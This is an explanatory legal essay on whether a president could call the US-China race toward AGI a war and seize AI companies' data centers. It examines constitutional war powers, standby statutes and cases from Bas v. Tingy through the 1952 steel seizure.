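# Can technological rivalry without fighting trigger a US president's war powers?

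## War, hostilities and emergency: the legal terms

War powers, in American constitutional law, are the powers to start, wage and support a war. The Constitution divides them between Congress and the president, and Congress has passed many statutes that give the president further powers in a war or an emergency. Most disputes about these powers concern actual fighting. But powerful countries also compete for years without fighting, by building weapons, cutting off each other's trade or breaking into each other's computers, and it is less clear how this competition affects a president's authority at home.

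The AI race, the competition between the United States and China to be first to build and use the most capable AI, is a contest of this kind. Suppose a president believes that the country that comes second in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, may never catch up. The president announces that the race is a war in all but name, and on that ground orders American AI companies to give the military first claim on their computing power and sends officials to take over the data centers of any company that refuses. Does the president have the power to do this when nobody has fired a shot?

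The answer depends on whether a war exists under the Constitution, whether the facts meet the condition in a particular statute, and who has the final say on either question. Lawyers and politicians often confuse these questions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson complained in his opinion that people spoke of "inherent", "war" and "emergency" powers "often interchangeably and without fixed or ascertainable meanings". A president claims an inherent power directly from the Constitution, without a statute, so it needs a different defense from a power that Congress has granted.

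### Who holds the war powers

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to provide and maintain a navy, and to make rules for the armed forces. Article II makes the president commander in chief. The president therefore commands forces that only Congress can create and pay for. Scholars disagree about much of what this division of powers implies. However, in *War Powers*, a law casebook chapter, Griffin and Waxman (2020) report broad agreement that it departed from the British system, in which the monarch decided on war and peace. They also find persuasive evidence that influential framers wanted Congress to control the decision in order to slow the country's path into war.

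The first full draft produced at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 gave Congress the power to "make" war. Pierce Butler of South Carolina preferred to give that power to the president. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to replace "make" with "declare", which according to Madison's notes would leave the president "the power to repel sudden attacks". Roger Sherman objected that "make" already allowed a president to repel an attack but not to "commence war", and that the new word would narrow Congress's power too much. The motion passed by eight states to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 2* (2024).

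Sherman had a point, because "declare" can be read to mean that Congress merely announces a war someone else has started. Justia's annotated Constitution, in *Declaration of War*, mentions that reading but finds it less likely, in light of the debates, than the simpler explanation that the delegates did not want a president to wait for Congress while an enemy attacked. The Heritage Foundation's *Declare War* sets out another argument, based on the usage of the time. The jurist Emmerich de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a nation declares itself an enemy from the moment it takes up arms. If an attack is itself a declaration, the power to declare war includes the decision to attack. Madison, who had helped write the clause, did not consider it a formality. In 1798 he told Thomas Jefferson that the executive was the branch "most interested in war, and most prone to it".

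Almost nobody disputes the exception for sudden attacks, but its limits are contested. Alexander Hamilton argued during Thomas Jefferson's presidency that a country under attack is already at war, so its president can fight back without approval from Congress. Griffin and Waxman show how far later administrations stretched the idea of defense. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson marched into Spanish Florida, razed Seminole villages and seized Spanish forts, and President James Monroe's administration justified all of it as protecting the Georgia border. In 1846 President James Polk ordered troops into territory that Mexico regarded as its own, and when they met Mexican forces he told Congress that Mexico had attacked first. The U.S. House of Representatives' history *Power to Declare War* describes the same broad reading of "defensive war" in a number of administrations, especially since 1945.

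Even a generous version of the exception requires an attack, or at least the threat of one, and a Chinese lead in AI is neither. The exception also concerns what a president may do with the armed forces. Whether it reaches private companies is a separate question, which Justice Harold Burton touched on when he voted against Truman in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Burton wrote that the situation, a threatened steel strike, was "not comparable to that of an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and he declined to say what powers a president might have in such a catastrophe.

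### Three triggers and what they open

A trigger is a fact or declaration that must exist before a president can use a legal power. Three kinds of trigger matter here, and each allows the president to use different powers.

The first is a war that exists under the Constitution, because Congress has declared or authorized it or because an enemy has begun it. Such a war allows the president to use the powers needed to fight it. For example, the Supreme Court held that the authorization of military force Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 allowed the government to detain enemy fighters captured in Afghanistan, since detention is "a fundamental incident of waging war". But a war does not automatically give the president control over the economy at home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*,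 a formal declaration of war activates many standby statutes, which are laws that take effect only when a named event occurs, whereas an authorization to use force activates none of them by itself. Congress last declared war in June 1942 and has since authorized several large wars without activating the domestic powers that a declaration would bring.

A president may also rely on a condition named in a statute. The imagined order to the AI companies resembles those allowed by section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (Armed Forces). The section lets a president, "in time of war or when war is imminent", order necessary products from any company, which must put the order ahead of its other business. The president may take immediate possession of a plant whose owner refuses the order if the plant makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily be converted to make them. The owner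 is entitled to a fair rent, and refusing the order is punishable by up to three years in prison.

The trigger in section 4882 does not mention a declaration by Congress, and the section does not define "imminent". A president who wanted to treat a technological rivalry as a war would find this more promising than the Constitution's text, but would still have to show that war with China was close, and that computing power or an AI model counts as a product or military supply of the kind the section covers. The Congressional Research Service, which in 2014 listed more than 250 standby powers with varying triggers, notes that courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean a formally declared war, and that Congress twice amended a law to correct them.

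The remaining trigger is a national emergency, which a president formally declares to activate powers Congress has already written into statutes. The best known is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict transactions that have a foreign link. A president could use it, for instance, to freeze the American assets of a Chinese AI company.

IEEPA also shows why it matters whether the trigger is a war or an emergency. Until 1977 presidents could use the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 in either. Congress then confined that act to wartime and wrote IEEPA, which grants fewer powers, for emergencies. The wartime act lets a president regulate certain purely domestic transactions and take ownership of foreign property in general. IEEPA does not allow the first, and it allows the second only for the property of foreigners involved in hostilities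 or attacks against the United States, under a power Congress added in 2001. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs either.

According to the Congressional Research Service, even without a war, a president can activate the great majority of the standby statutes, including many of the most sweeping, simply by proclaiming a national emergency. Calling the AI race a war may therefore add less power than it seems to, except where the power a president wants, such as the power under section 4882 to seize plants, depends on war or the approach of war.

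### Jackson's three categories of presidential power

If no statute fits, the president must rely on inherent power. Judges usually begin their analysis with the scheme in Jackson's opinion in the steel case. Jackson, who knew the arguments for presidential power from his time as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, wrote that the president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" according to what Congress has done.

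1. When Congress has authorized an action, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its maximum. It consists of the president's own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate. An order to a manufacturer under section 4882, with war truly imminent, would belong here.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority or nobody knows quite how it divides. Jackson thought that the outcome in such cases would depend more on the pressure of events than on abstract theory.
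3. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". Only the president's own constitutional powers remain, minus whatever powers Congress has over the same subject. A court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress had no right to interfere.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had not explicitly banned the seizure, but it had provided other ways for the government to obtain what it needed, and Truman had used none of them. The same reasoning could count against a president who took over data centers while ignoring the procedures Congress has set for military orders.

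In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about claims against Iran, the Supreme Court described the categories as points along a spectrum and added that Congress can hardly anticipate every international crisis in detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) infers that Congress may need to forbid an action fairly specifically before a court will place it in the third category, where a president is very likely to lose. The report finds only one case in which the Court upheld a president's defiance of a foreign policy statute, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned the recognition of foreign states rather than the control of industry.

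The middle category gives a president more power to act, and that power can grow because courts treat long practice as evidence of what the Constitution means. If presidents repeatedly claim a power and Congress does not protest, or considers a bill to restrict them but fails to pass it, judges may conclude that Congress has accepted the claim. Courts often dismiss such disputes as political questions or find that the people suing have no right to sue, which in practice leaves the decision to whichever branch acts.

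### One word, read two ways

Presidents tend to read "war" narrowly when the word would limit their power and broadly when it would expand it. Truman did both over Korea. In 1950 he told reporters, "We are not at war," a remark that Reason's *A War by Any Other Name* (2026) places at the start of a long line of euphemisms. His State Department defended the intervention as an "international police action" that needed no vote in Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 7* (2024). Two years later, his lawyers told the Supreme Court that having American troops in Korea helped to justify taking the steel mills. Justice Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president enlarge his power at home by sending troops abroad on his own authority.

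President Donald Trump has been unusually open about the narrow reading. "As a military operation, I don't need any approvals," he said of the bombing of Iran in March 2026, whereas for a war "you're supposed to get approval from Congress", according to Reason's *Trump's 'Military Operation' Wordplay Can't Hide Iran War* (2026). But he called the campaign a war in the same speech in which he first explained why he would not, according to Axios' *Trump says he won't call Iran conflict a war* (2026). The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, places a 60-day limit on military action without Congress's approval. When that limit arrived, Trump wrote that it did not apply because the war had in effect ended with a ceasefire in early April, PBS reported.

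In the autumn of 2025, after American forces had begun to attack boats in the Caribbean, the Trump administration declared that the country was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the drug cartels, according to a memo obtained by Madhani and Mascaro of the Associated Press. Legal specialists quoted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump 'determined' the US is now in a war with drug cartels* (2025) explained that in an armed conflict a government may lawfully kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, hold them indefinitely without trial and prosecute them in military courts. Yet the administration reportedly also told Congress that the same strikes did not amount to "hostilities", an undefined term that determines when the 60-day limit starts (Euronews, 2025).

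"Armed conflict" is a term of international law, "hostilities" belongs to one American statute and "war" to the Constitution. The same events can satisfy one test and fail another, so a government lawyer could answer that there is no contradiction here. This is a good reason to keep the terms separate, but it does not explain why doubtful cases so regularly come out in the president's favor. In the case of Iran, Trump gave the reason himself. The habit extends to Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson also denied that the country was at war with Iran, and by the time the 60 days ran out, the Senate had rejected six attempts to stop the campaign.

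A president who called the AI race a war would be relying on the broad reading without any fighting to support it. Jackson accepted that a state of war can exist without a declaration, but he denied that even a real war would let the commander in chief seize the industries that supply the army unless Congress had agreed. He also thought nothing in the Constitution was plainer than that the declaration of a war "is entrusted only to Congress". If the rivalry with China is a war and China has not attacked, it is for Congress to declare it, and if the rivalry is not a war, the president needs a statute that applies in peacetime.

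## The naval war with France and the Civil War blockade

In 1800 and again in 1863, the Supreme Court held that fighting could be a war even though Congress had not declared one. A president might argue that if a war can exist without a declaration, it can also exist without a battle, so it matters how the justices defined war.

### A limited war with France

In the late 1790s French warships and privateers (privately owned ships that a government licenses to attack enemy shipping) were seizing American merchant vessels. President John Adams wanted to fight back but had almost no navy, which Griffin and Waxman note was partly why he had to submit his plans to Congress. Congress then authorized the fighting in stages. Chief Justice John Marshall reviewed the statutes in order in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Talbot v. Seeman* (1801). In May 1798 Congress allowed American warships to capture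 armed French vessels that had attacked American shipping or were waiting off the coast to do so. In June it let merchant ships defend themselves and keep the attackers they captured. In July it let the navy take any armed French vessel on the high seas, and gave privately armed American ships the same power.

Congress never declared war, and Americans friendly to France called the conflict unconstitutional for that reason. Their objections led to the name historians use for it, the Quasi-War.

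In *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the fighting with France was a war. The case was a dispute over salvage, the share of a ship's value that a crew can claim from the owner for rescuing it. In April 1799 the American warship *Ganges* recaptured the *Eliza*, a merchant ship that a French privateer had taken three weeks earlier. A 1798 statute set the share at one eighth, but a statute of March 1799 raised it to one half for a ship retaken from "the enemy" after more than 96 hours. Lawyers for John Bas, the master of the *Eliza*, argued that Congress had written the higher rate for some future declared war and that France was not legally an enemy. All four justices who gave opinions sided with Tingy, the captain of the *Ganges*.

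Justice Bushrod Washington distinguished perfect war from imperfect war. A perfect war is formally declared. In it "one whole nation is at war with another whole nation", and every member of the first may attack every member of the second, anywhere. An imperfect war is limited to certain places, persons and things, and the people who fight it may do only what they have been specifically authorized to do. Washington considered both to be public wars because the two governments authorize the fighting in each.

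Justice Samuel Chase wrote that Congress could either declare a general war or wage one "limited in place, in objects, and in time". International law governs how far a general war can go, he explained, while a partial war can go only as far as American statutes allow. Congress had not authorized anyone to fight the French on land, capture unarmed French ships or take armed ones lying in a French port, so no American could lawfully do these things. Chase attributed Congress's caution to politics. Many Americans still felt warmly toward the French republic, and he suspected that the public had not been ready for a full declaration.

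An imperfect war is therefore a smaller war, but it still involves fighting. Washington's test was a "contention by force" between two nations, and to show that France was an enemy he described armed ships of the two countries trying to subdue each other at sea. His account of what Congress had done by March 1799 also includes measures that rivals take in peacetime, such as raising an army, cutting off trade and ending a treaty. But nothing in his opinion suggests that these measures would have made France an enemy without the fighting at sea. Even if a court accepted that the AI race was an imperfect war, the president would gain only the powers that Congress had already granted for it.

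Marshall was willing to read such grants generously. The ship in *Talbot v. Seeman*, the *Amelia*, belonged to a merchant in neutral Hamburg. A French warship had captured it and put a French crew aboard, and Captain Talbot of the *Constitution* retook it nine days later. The statutes allowed the navy to capture armed French vessels, but the *Amelia* was not strictly French. Marshall reasoned that because the Constitution gives "the whole powers of war" to Congress, its statutes were the only guide. He concluded that when Congress authorized some acts of hostility, it must also have authorized what naturally goes with them, since an armed ship with a French crew threatened American trade no matter who owned it. Talbot and his crew got one sixth of the net value.

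### The officer who obeyed the president

Three years later Marshall ruled against a captain who had followed orders that went further than Congress allowed. In February 1799 Congress had banned American ships from trading with France and its colonies. The statute let the president instruct naval commanders to stop suspicious American ships at sea and seize those sailing *to* a French port. The secretary of the navy sent the captains a copy, with a letter telling them not to let American ships "bound to or from French ports" escape by using Danish or other foreign papers.

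That December, Captain Little of the frigate *Boston* seized the *Flying Fish*, which was carrying coffee from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. Little had some reason to doubt the ship's Danish papers. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the master spoke English with a perfect American accent. But the ship was Danish, and the statute would not have allowed its capture even if it had been American, because it was sailing *from* a French port. A lower court ordered the captors to pay $8,504 in damages.

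In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme*, Marshall accepted that the executive's reading of the law was "much better calculated to give it effect", since shipowners could easily evade a law that covered only outward voyages. He admitted that he had first wanted to excuse Little, because armies and navies depend on obedience and the injured owner could have sought compensation from the government. His colleagues changed his mind. The Court held that the president's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain ...", and Little had to pay damages.

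Marshall added that if Congress had not legislated, it was "by no means clear" that the president lacked the authority to order such seizures as commander in chief and as the officer charged with executing the laws. But Congress had specified how the navy was to enforce the ban, so the president could not choose another way. Almost 150 years later, Justice Jackson built the same distinction into his categories in the steel case. Officials sent by a president to take over a data center would be in Little's position if Congress had already specified when the government may take a plant.

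Scholars disagree about how much more these three cases establish. The clause of the Constitution that lets Congress declare war also lets it grant "Letters of Marque and Reprisal", licenses for private parties to seize foreign property by force. Charles Lofgren argued during the Vietnam War that this second power covers every kind of undeclared war, and many scholars since then have read the French cases the same way. John Hart Ely concluded that "all wars, big or small" needed legislative approval. Sidak (2005), in *The Quasi War Cases*, rejects this reading. He argues that letters of marque concerned the line between public and private warfare, not the line between Congress and the president, and that the cases are about the legality of capturing ships. He writes that the Supreme Court cited them for almost nothing else in the two centuries that followed.

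Sidak is right that none of the three cases involved a president who had gone to war alone, because Congress had legislated first in each. Marshall mentioned "the whole powers of war" to explain why he was reading statutes, not to settle a dispute between the branches. *Little v. Barreme* is harder to read as only about the law of capture, since the Court made an officer pay damages for following a presidential order during a naval conflict. Sidak's argument concerns a president's freedom to use military force, so even if he is right, a president would not necessarily gain any power over companies at home by calling a rivalry a war.

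### Lincoln's blockade

In April 1861, after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter, President Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of Southern ports. Congress was in recess until July 4 and did not authorize a ban on trade with the rebel states until July 13. By then the navy had already captured the four ships whose owners later appealed to the Supreme Court. The *Amy Warwick* was bringing coffee from Rio de Janeiro, and its captain did not know about the war. The *Crenshaw* was leaving Virginia with tobacco for Liverpool. The *Hiawatha*, a British ship with a similar cargo, had waited two days for a tow down the James River and so missed the deadline for neutral ships to leave. The *Brilliante* was Mexican and carried flour.

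Under international law, only a country at war could blockade ports and keep the neutral ships it caught. The owners therefore argued that there had been no war when the navy took their ships, since Congress had neither declared nor recognized one. Carlisle, who represented the owner of the *Brilliante*, pointed out that the administration had told foreign governments throughout 1861 that this was a domestic insurrection and that treating the rebels as a party to a war would be an outrage. Now it claimed rights that belong only to a party to a war. He also scorned the argument that the president could do whatever was needed to save the nation. He told the Court that the Constitution "knows no such word" as necessity, and he thought the argument would make the president a dictator.

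Richard Henry Dana, arguing for the government, replied that war is "a state of things" and does not depend on Congress passing a law. If another country attacked while Congress was away, the president had to be able to respond with war before the members could return. But Dana said that only Congress had the right to start a war as a voluntary act.

In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier, writing for the majority, defined war as the "state in which a nation prosecutes its right by force." He agreed with Dana that the president cannot initiate or declare a war against a foreign nation or an American state. But when an enemy makes war, the president is "bound to accept the challenge" without waiting for Congress. Grier wrote that Lincoln had to meet the rebellion "in the shape it presented itself", and that no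 name he or Congress gave it could change the fact that it was a war.

Grier also held that the president, not the judges, should decide whether the resistance had grown so serious that the rebels had to be treated as a party to a war. "He must determine what degree of force the crisis demands," he wrote, quoting an earlier authority, and he called the blockade proclamation "official and conclusive evidence" that a state of war existed. But Grier did not rely solely on the president's own authority, since acts of 1795 and 1807 already allowed a president to use the militia, the army and the navy against invasion and insurrection. In August 1861 Congress had retroactively approved Lincoln's military orders. Grier thought this approval would have cured any defect, though he did not concede that there was one.

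Justice Samuel Nelson dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roger Taney and two others. He accepted that Lincoln could fight the rebellion under the acts of 1795 and 1807, whether with one regiment or fifty. But Nelson considered this law enforcement on a very large scale, directed at the people actually in rebellion. War in the "legal sense", by contrast, turned everyone living in enemy territory into an enemy, whatever their loyalties, and exposed their property to capture. He thought that only Congress could bring about such a change, and that it had done so on July 13, after the navy had seized all four ships.

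He was also unpersuaded by the majority's emphasis on the size of the conflict, which he called war only in a "material sense". He asked how many troops it took to create a war, if calling them out could create one. He answered the objection that a president could not wait for Congress in a crisis by saying that Congress could assemble within thirty days and that the president could use all the armed forces in the meantime.

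### Whether a war can exist without fighting

Under Nelson's dissent, a president could not declare that a rivalry has become a war, because a legal state of war depends on Congress. A president would instead cite Grier's majority opinion, whose language is broad enough for a government lawyer to say that a technological contest is simply the shape a modern war takes. Grier also warned against crippling the government with "subtle definitions and ingenious sophisms". But he named the facts that made the conflict of 1861 a war, and few of them have a counterpart in a rivalry.

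| What Grier relied on | The South in 1861 | A rivalry without fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Two organized powers | The seceding states had formed a government and claimed independence | Present: both rivals are sovereign states |
| Armies in use | The rebels had raised armies to resist the Union | Both sides have armies, but neither is using them against the other |
| An attack | Fort Sumter | None |
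| Territory held by force | A boundary "marked by lines of bayonets" | None |
| Interrupted justice | The rebels had expelled the federal courts | American courts are open |
| Recognition abroad | Britain proclaimed its neutrality in May 1861 and other countries followed | No two parties at war for others to be neutral between |

Only the first of these is clearly present, and it would be present between any two countries, including close allies.

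Grier called money and trade the "sinews of war" and upheld the navy's right to cut them by capturing cargo at sea, but he treated that right as a result of being at war. The blockade was lawful because there was already a war, so a country's decision to cut off a rival's supplies cannot by itself show that a war exists. A president who pointed to trade restrictions on China as proof of a war would be reversing Grier's argument.

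Grier's deference to Lincoln is a more serious difficulty. His sentence about the blockade, read alone, makes a proclamation conclusive evidence of a war, so a president could perhaps create the evidence by issuing one. But Grier had first found for himself that there was a war, a fact he said the Court was "bound to notice and to know". He left the president to judge whether "armed hostile resistance" had become serious enough to call for the measures of a war. That gave the president wide latitude over how to answer force, but Grier did not say that a president could find force where there was none. His remark about names also counts against a president who tried this. If calling a war an insurrection does not change what it is, calling a competition a war presumably does not either.

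A threat that has not yet led to fighting comes closer to triggering war powers than a competition does, but here too there was a statute. The act of 1795 let the president call out the militia when the country was "in imminent danger of invasion", so Congress had already decided what a president could do before any fighting began. A modern law similarly lets the president seize plants when war is imminent. Neither law would have been necessary if danger alone gave the president war powers.

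Another way to test the claim is to ask what else would follow from it. Nelson listed the effects of a legal state of war as lawyers of his time understood them: trade between the two countries becomes unlawful, contracts between their citizens are void or suspended, partnerships dissolve and treaties lapse. A president who called the AI race a war in this sense would have to accept that American companies' ordinary contracts in China were no longer enforceable. Such a president seems much more likely to want the extra powers without these consequences.

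### Enemy property on American soil

Even a war with China declared by Congress would not automatically let a president seize property inside the United States. The owner of some pine timber had established this in court by 1814. The timber had belonged to British merchants, who loaded it on an American ship bound from Savannah to Plymouth, England. An embargo stopped the voyage in April 1812, and the ship went to New Bedford, Massachusetts, where it was still loaded when Congress declared war on Britain in June. That autumn the ship's owners unloaded the timber into a tidal creek, where its ends rested on the mud at low water. The merchants' agent sold it to an American, Armitz Brown, in November, and the following April the local federal prosecutor asked a court to confiscate it as enemy property.

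In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. United States* (1814), Marshall treated the timber as though it were still British and ruled against the government. He wrote that war "gives the right to confiscate, but does not itself confiscate". Under the Constitution, Congress had to decide whether to use that right, and it had passed no law covering enemy goods already in the country when war broke out. Marshall thought this was a question "rather of policy than of law". An enemy would probably treat American property abroad as the United States treated enemy property at home, and it was up to the legislature to weigh such risks. He also cited the law on enemy aliens, which gives the president wide powers over citizens of a hostile country, reasoning that Congress would have had no reason to grant those powers if a declaration of war already conferred them.

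Justice Joseph Story disagreed. He argued that when Congress declared war and told the president to carry it into effect, it gave him every means of fighting that international law permits, unless it said otherwise. Story wrote that the president "must have all the right of modern warfare vested in him" or none of it. He asked how a president could invade Canada if every capture on land required its own statute.

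The decision is a little weaker as a precedent against presidents because no president had ordered the seizure. A private individual had taken the timber, and the prosecutor had acted on his own view of his duty. But Marshall considered and rejected the argument that the executive could seize such property in carrying out the laws of war. Congress has since passed the kind of law he found missing, including the wartime act that lets a president take ownership of foreign property.

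Even Story's theory would give little support to a president who wanted to take over American data centers. It applies to enemy property in a war that Congress has declared, and the data centers belong to American companies.

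## Korea and the steel mills, 1952

In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry during a war that Congress had neither declared nor authorized. Abraham Lincoln had been responding to an attack on the United States, but the Korean War began when North Korea attacked South Korea. The American companies that owned the mills sued, and the Supreme Court had to decide how much power a large undeclared war gives a president at home.

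### A war without a vote

The Korean War clearly involved fighting. The Congressional Research Service counts over 5.7 million American military personnel and over 36,000 American casualties in the war. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing before it ended, put the casualties at more than 108,000, presumably because he included the wounded. Truman's State Department listed 85 earlier occasions when presidents had sent forces abroad without a vote in Congress, but none approached this scale.

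North Korea invaded South Korea in late June 1950. Truman ordered American planes and ships into the fighting about a day before the United Nations Security Council authorized force. Dudziak's *The Gloss of War* uses archival records to explain why Truman did not ask Congress for authorization. In the first days, his staff did not consider it. His aide George Elsey wrote that June 27 would have been the right time for a resolution, "but apparently nobody thought of it".

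On July 3 Truman met his advisers, who had two draft resolutions ready. Secretary of State Dean Acheson urged him to address Congress. General Omar Bradley wanted to avoid a long debate, and Senate majority leader Scott Lucas worried that a speech might sound like a request for a declaration of war. Truman replied that this was exactly the point. He said that he was acting as commander in chief and that it was up to Congress to propose a resolution. He also said he had to be careful not to appear to bypass Congress. He postponed the decision, and Elsey soon thought it was too late to win a nearly unanimous vote.

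Senator Robert Taft, who would have supported a resolution, told the Senate that Truman had "no legal authority for what he has done". He warned that if senators did not protest, Congress would permanently lose its right to declare war. Devins and Fisher write in *The Steel Seizure Case* (2002) that Truman also ignored a 1945 statute that required congressional approval before American forces joined a United Nations action.

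Nobody tested Truman's theory of the war in court, and Congress extended the draft and funded the fighting. Some scholars regard this support as a kind of joint authorization. Dudziak objects that legislators usually rally behind a president once troops are under fire, so the important vote would have been one to authorize the war, which Truman never requested.

The steel dispute began over wages. The union accepted a federal wage board's recommendations, but the companies rejected them. A few hours before a strike due to start on April 9, 1952, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running. The order cited the national emergency Truman had proclaimed in 1950 and the soldiers in "deadly combat" in Korea. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

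Devins and Fisher describe a hearing at which Homer Baldridge of the Justice Department told Judge David Pine that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power. Pine asked whether the courts could review whether an emergency existed, and Baldridge said they could not. Pine ruled against the government, and the newspapers praised him for it. Before the Supreme Court, the government relied more on the defense programs that Congress had enacted. Solicitor General Philip Perlman still insisted that "we are under war conditions", but Justices Robert Jackson and Felix Frankfurter answered that Congress did not see Korea as a war.

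### Six opinions against the president

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, and they disagreed on how much the war mattered. Dudziak points out that no justice used the name "Korean War". Most of them wrote of an emergency or a crisis, much as Truman did.

Justice Hugo Black, who wrote for the Court, gave the war almost no weight. The government had cited cases that upheld broad powers for military commanders in a "theater of war", the area where armies are fighting. Black allowed that the concept might be expanding, but he denied that it could let a president take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. He called that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". On this reasoning, Korea's legal status as a war does not matter, because the fighting was in Asia and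 the mills were in the United States. The same reasoning would apply to American data centers during a war in the Pacific.

Jackson took the war more seriously. The government had argued that because Truman sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he also had an "affirmative power" to seize the means of supplying them. Jackson called this doctrine alarming. Without deciding the legal status of the Korean conflict, he assumed that the country was in a war in fact and asked whether that would allow a commander in chief to seize the industries that supplied the army.

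Jackson thought it would not, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to "raise and support" armies and to "provide and maintain" a navy, which makes supplying the forces primarily its job. He also cited the Third Amendment, which requires the government to follow a manner set by law when it houses soldiers in private homes during a war. If a president needs a statute to take private housing in wartime, it would be odd if he could take a steel mill without one. Jackson would give a president the widest latitude in using armed force "against the outside world", but he did not accept that this made the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

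Jackson then considered whether an emergency could give the president the power that the war did not. The framers knew what emergencies were, he wrote, yet the only crisis power they expressly provided was the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had feared that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His main example was Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend individual rights if public order was seriously disturbed. German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights, and they were never restored. In Britain, Parliament gave ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but it could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government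 only when someone other than the executive controls them.

Frankfurter accepted that a long and unbroken practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could become a "gloss" on the president's constitutional power, so he counted the earlier seizures. Woodrow Wilson had acted under statutes, or at least claimed to. Franklin Roosevelt had made twelve seizures before Congress passed a broader seizure law in 1943. Existing laws covered three of them, and six came after Congress declared war in December 1941. Frankfurter thought the remaining three, all from the second half of 1941, were far too few to establish a practice.

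Frankfurter left out the wartime seizures because Congress had declared no war over Korea, and he seems to have regarded a declaration as "the only constitutional way" for the country to be at war. No other justice came as close to saying that Korea was not a war. Read literally, the phrase is hard to reconcile with *Bas v. Tingy*, in which the Court had recognized a war that Congress authorized but never declared. Frankfurter did not need to resolve this, since Congress had not authorized the fighting in Korea either and Perlman had given up any claim to the powers of a declared war. At most, Frankfurter wrote, the conflict showed that Congress might have been wise to give the president more authority, which did not mean that it had done so.

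Justice William Douglas agreed that the emergency was real, but he wrote that it "did not create power" and only marked an occasion for using it. He also noted that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay the owner when it takes over a plant, even for a week. Only Congress can raise the money, so Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorize the seizure or make it lawful afterwards. This argument would apply equally to a data center, whether or not the country is at war.

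Justices Harold Burton and Tom Clark left open the possibility of broader presidential power in an emergency. Burton, who had set aside the case of an imminent invasion, also noted that nobody was describing the seizure as a military command to a nation waging "total war" or about to face one. He did not say what a president could do in those situations. Clark concluded that the Constitution grants a president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency". Where Congress has set no procedure for a crisis, he wrote, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had set procedures, and he relied on *Little v. Barreme*, the case of the captain who seized a Danish ship on the president's orders.

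### Vinson's case for the seizure

Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had lost sight of the circumstances. He began with Korea, where Americans had been fighting for almost two years, but presented the war as one part of a much larger danger. He wrote that the world had barely recovered from one global war and faced the threat of "another and more terrifying" one. The Soviet Union had the largest air force in the world, according to the government's brief, and ground forces much larger than those available to the United States and its allies.

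Vinson then showed how far Congress had committed the country to meeting this danger. The Senate had approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2. In 1949 it had approved the North Atlantic Treaty, whose members agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Since the invasion of South Korea, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid to allies. The Defense Department's annual budget had risen from an average of less than $13 billion to $60 billion, and the armed forces had grown to more than 3.5 million people. Vinson argued that Truman was carrying out programs that Congress had enacted, all of which needed steel, rather than inventing a policy of his own.

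The evidence about steel was also strong. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett swore that 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. Of another form of steel, 35 percent went into ammunition, and 80 percent of that ammunition went to Korea. Lovett said the troops there were holding the line with ammunition rather than with their lives. There were no appreciable stocks of steel. The companies did not contest any of this. Their lawyer said the mills would run again "sooner or later", which Vinson thought would be little comfort to the soldiers.

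Vinson argued that a president may act to save the programs Congress has enacted until Congress can act. He cited Lincoln, who seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington without a statute. Congress later confirmed his power to do so. Truman had told Congress about the steel seizure within hours and again twelve days later, and had acknowledged that it could reject his action. The owners could expect compensation. If the president had to wait for a new law, Vinson wrote, he would be powerless when the need was greatest and nobody else could act.

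The argument is powerful, and the majority's replies do not fully answer it. Frankfurter said Lincoln's railroad seizures were different because fighting had already stopped troops from reaching the capital along those lines. He also quoted a senator's assurance in 1950 that Congress would stay close at hand throughout the emergency and could quickly pass a law if a serious strike threatened. Douglas admitted that the toll of delay might include lost war production and "perhaps even lives", but he accepted this as a consequence of dividing power among three branches.

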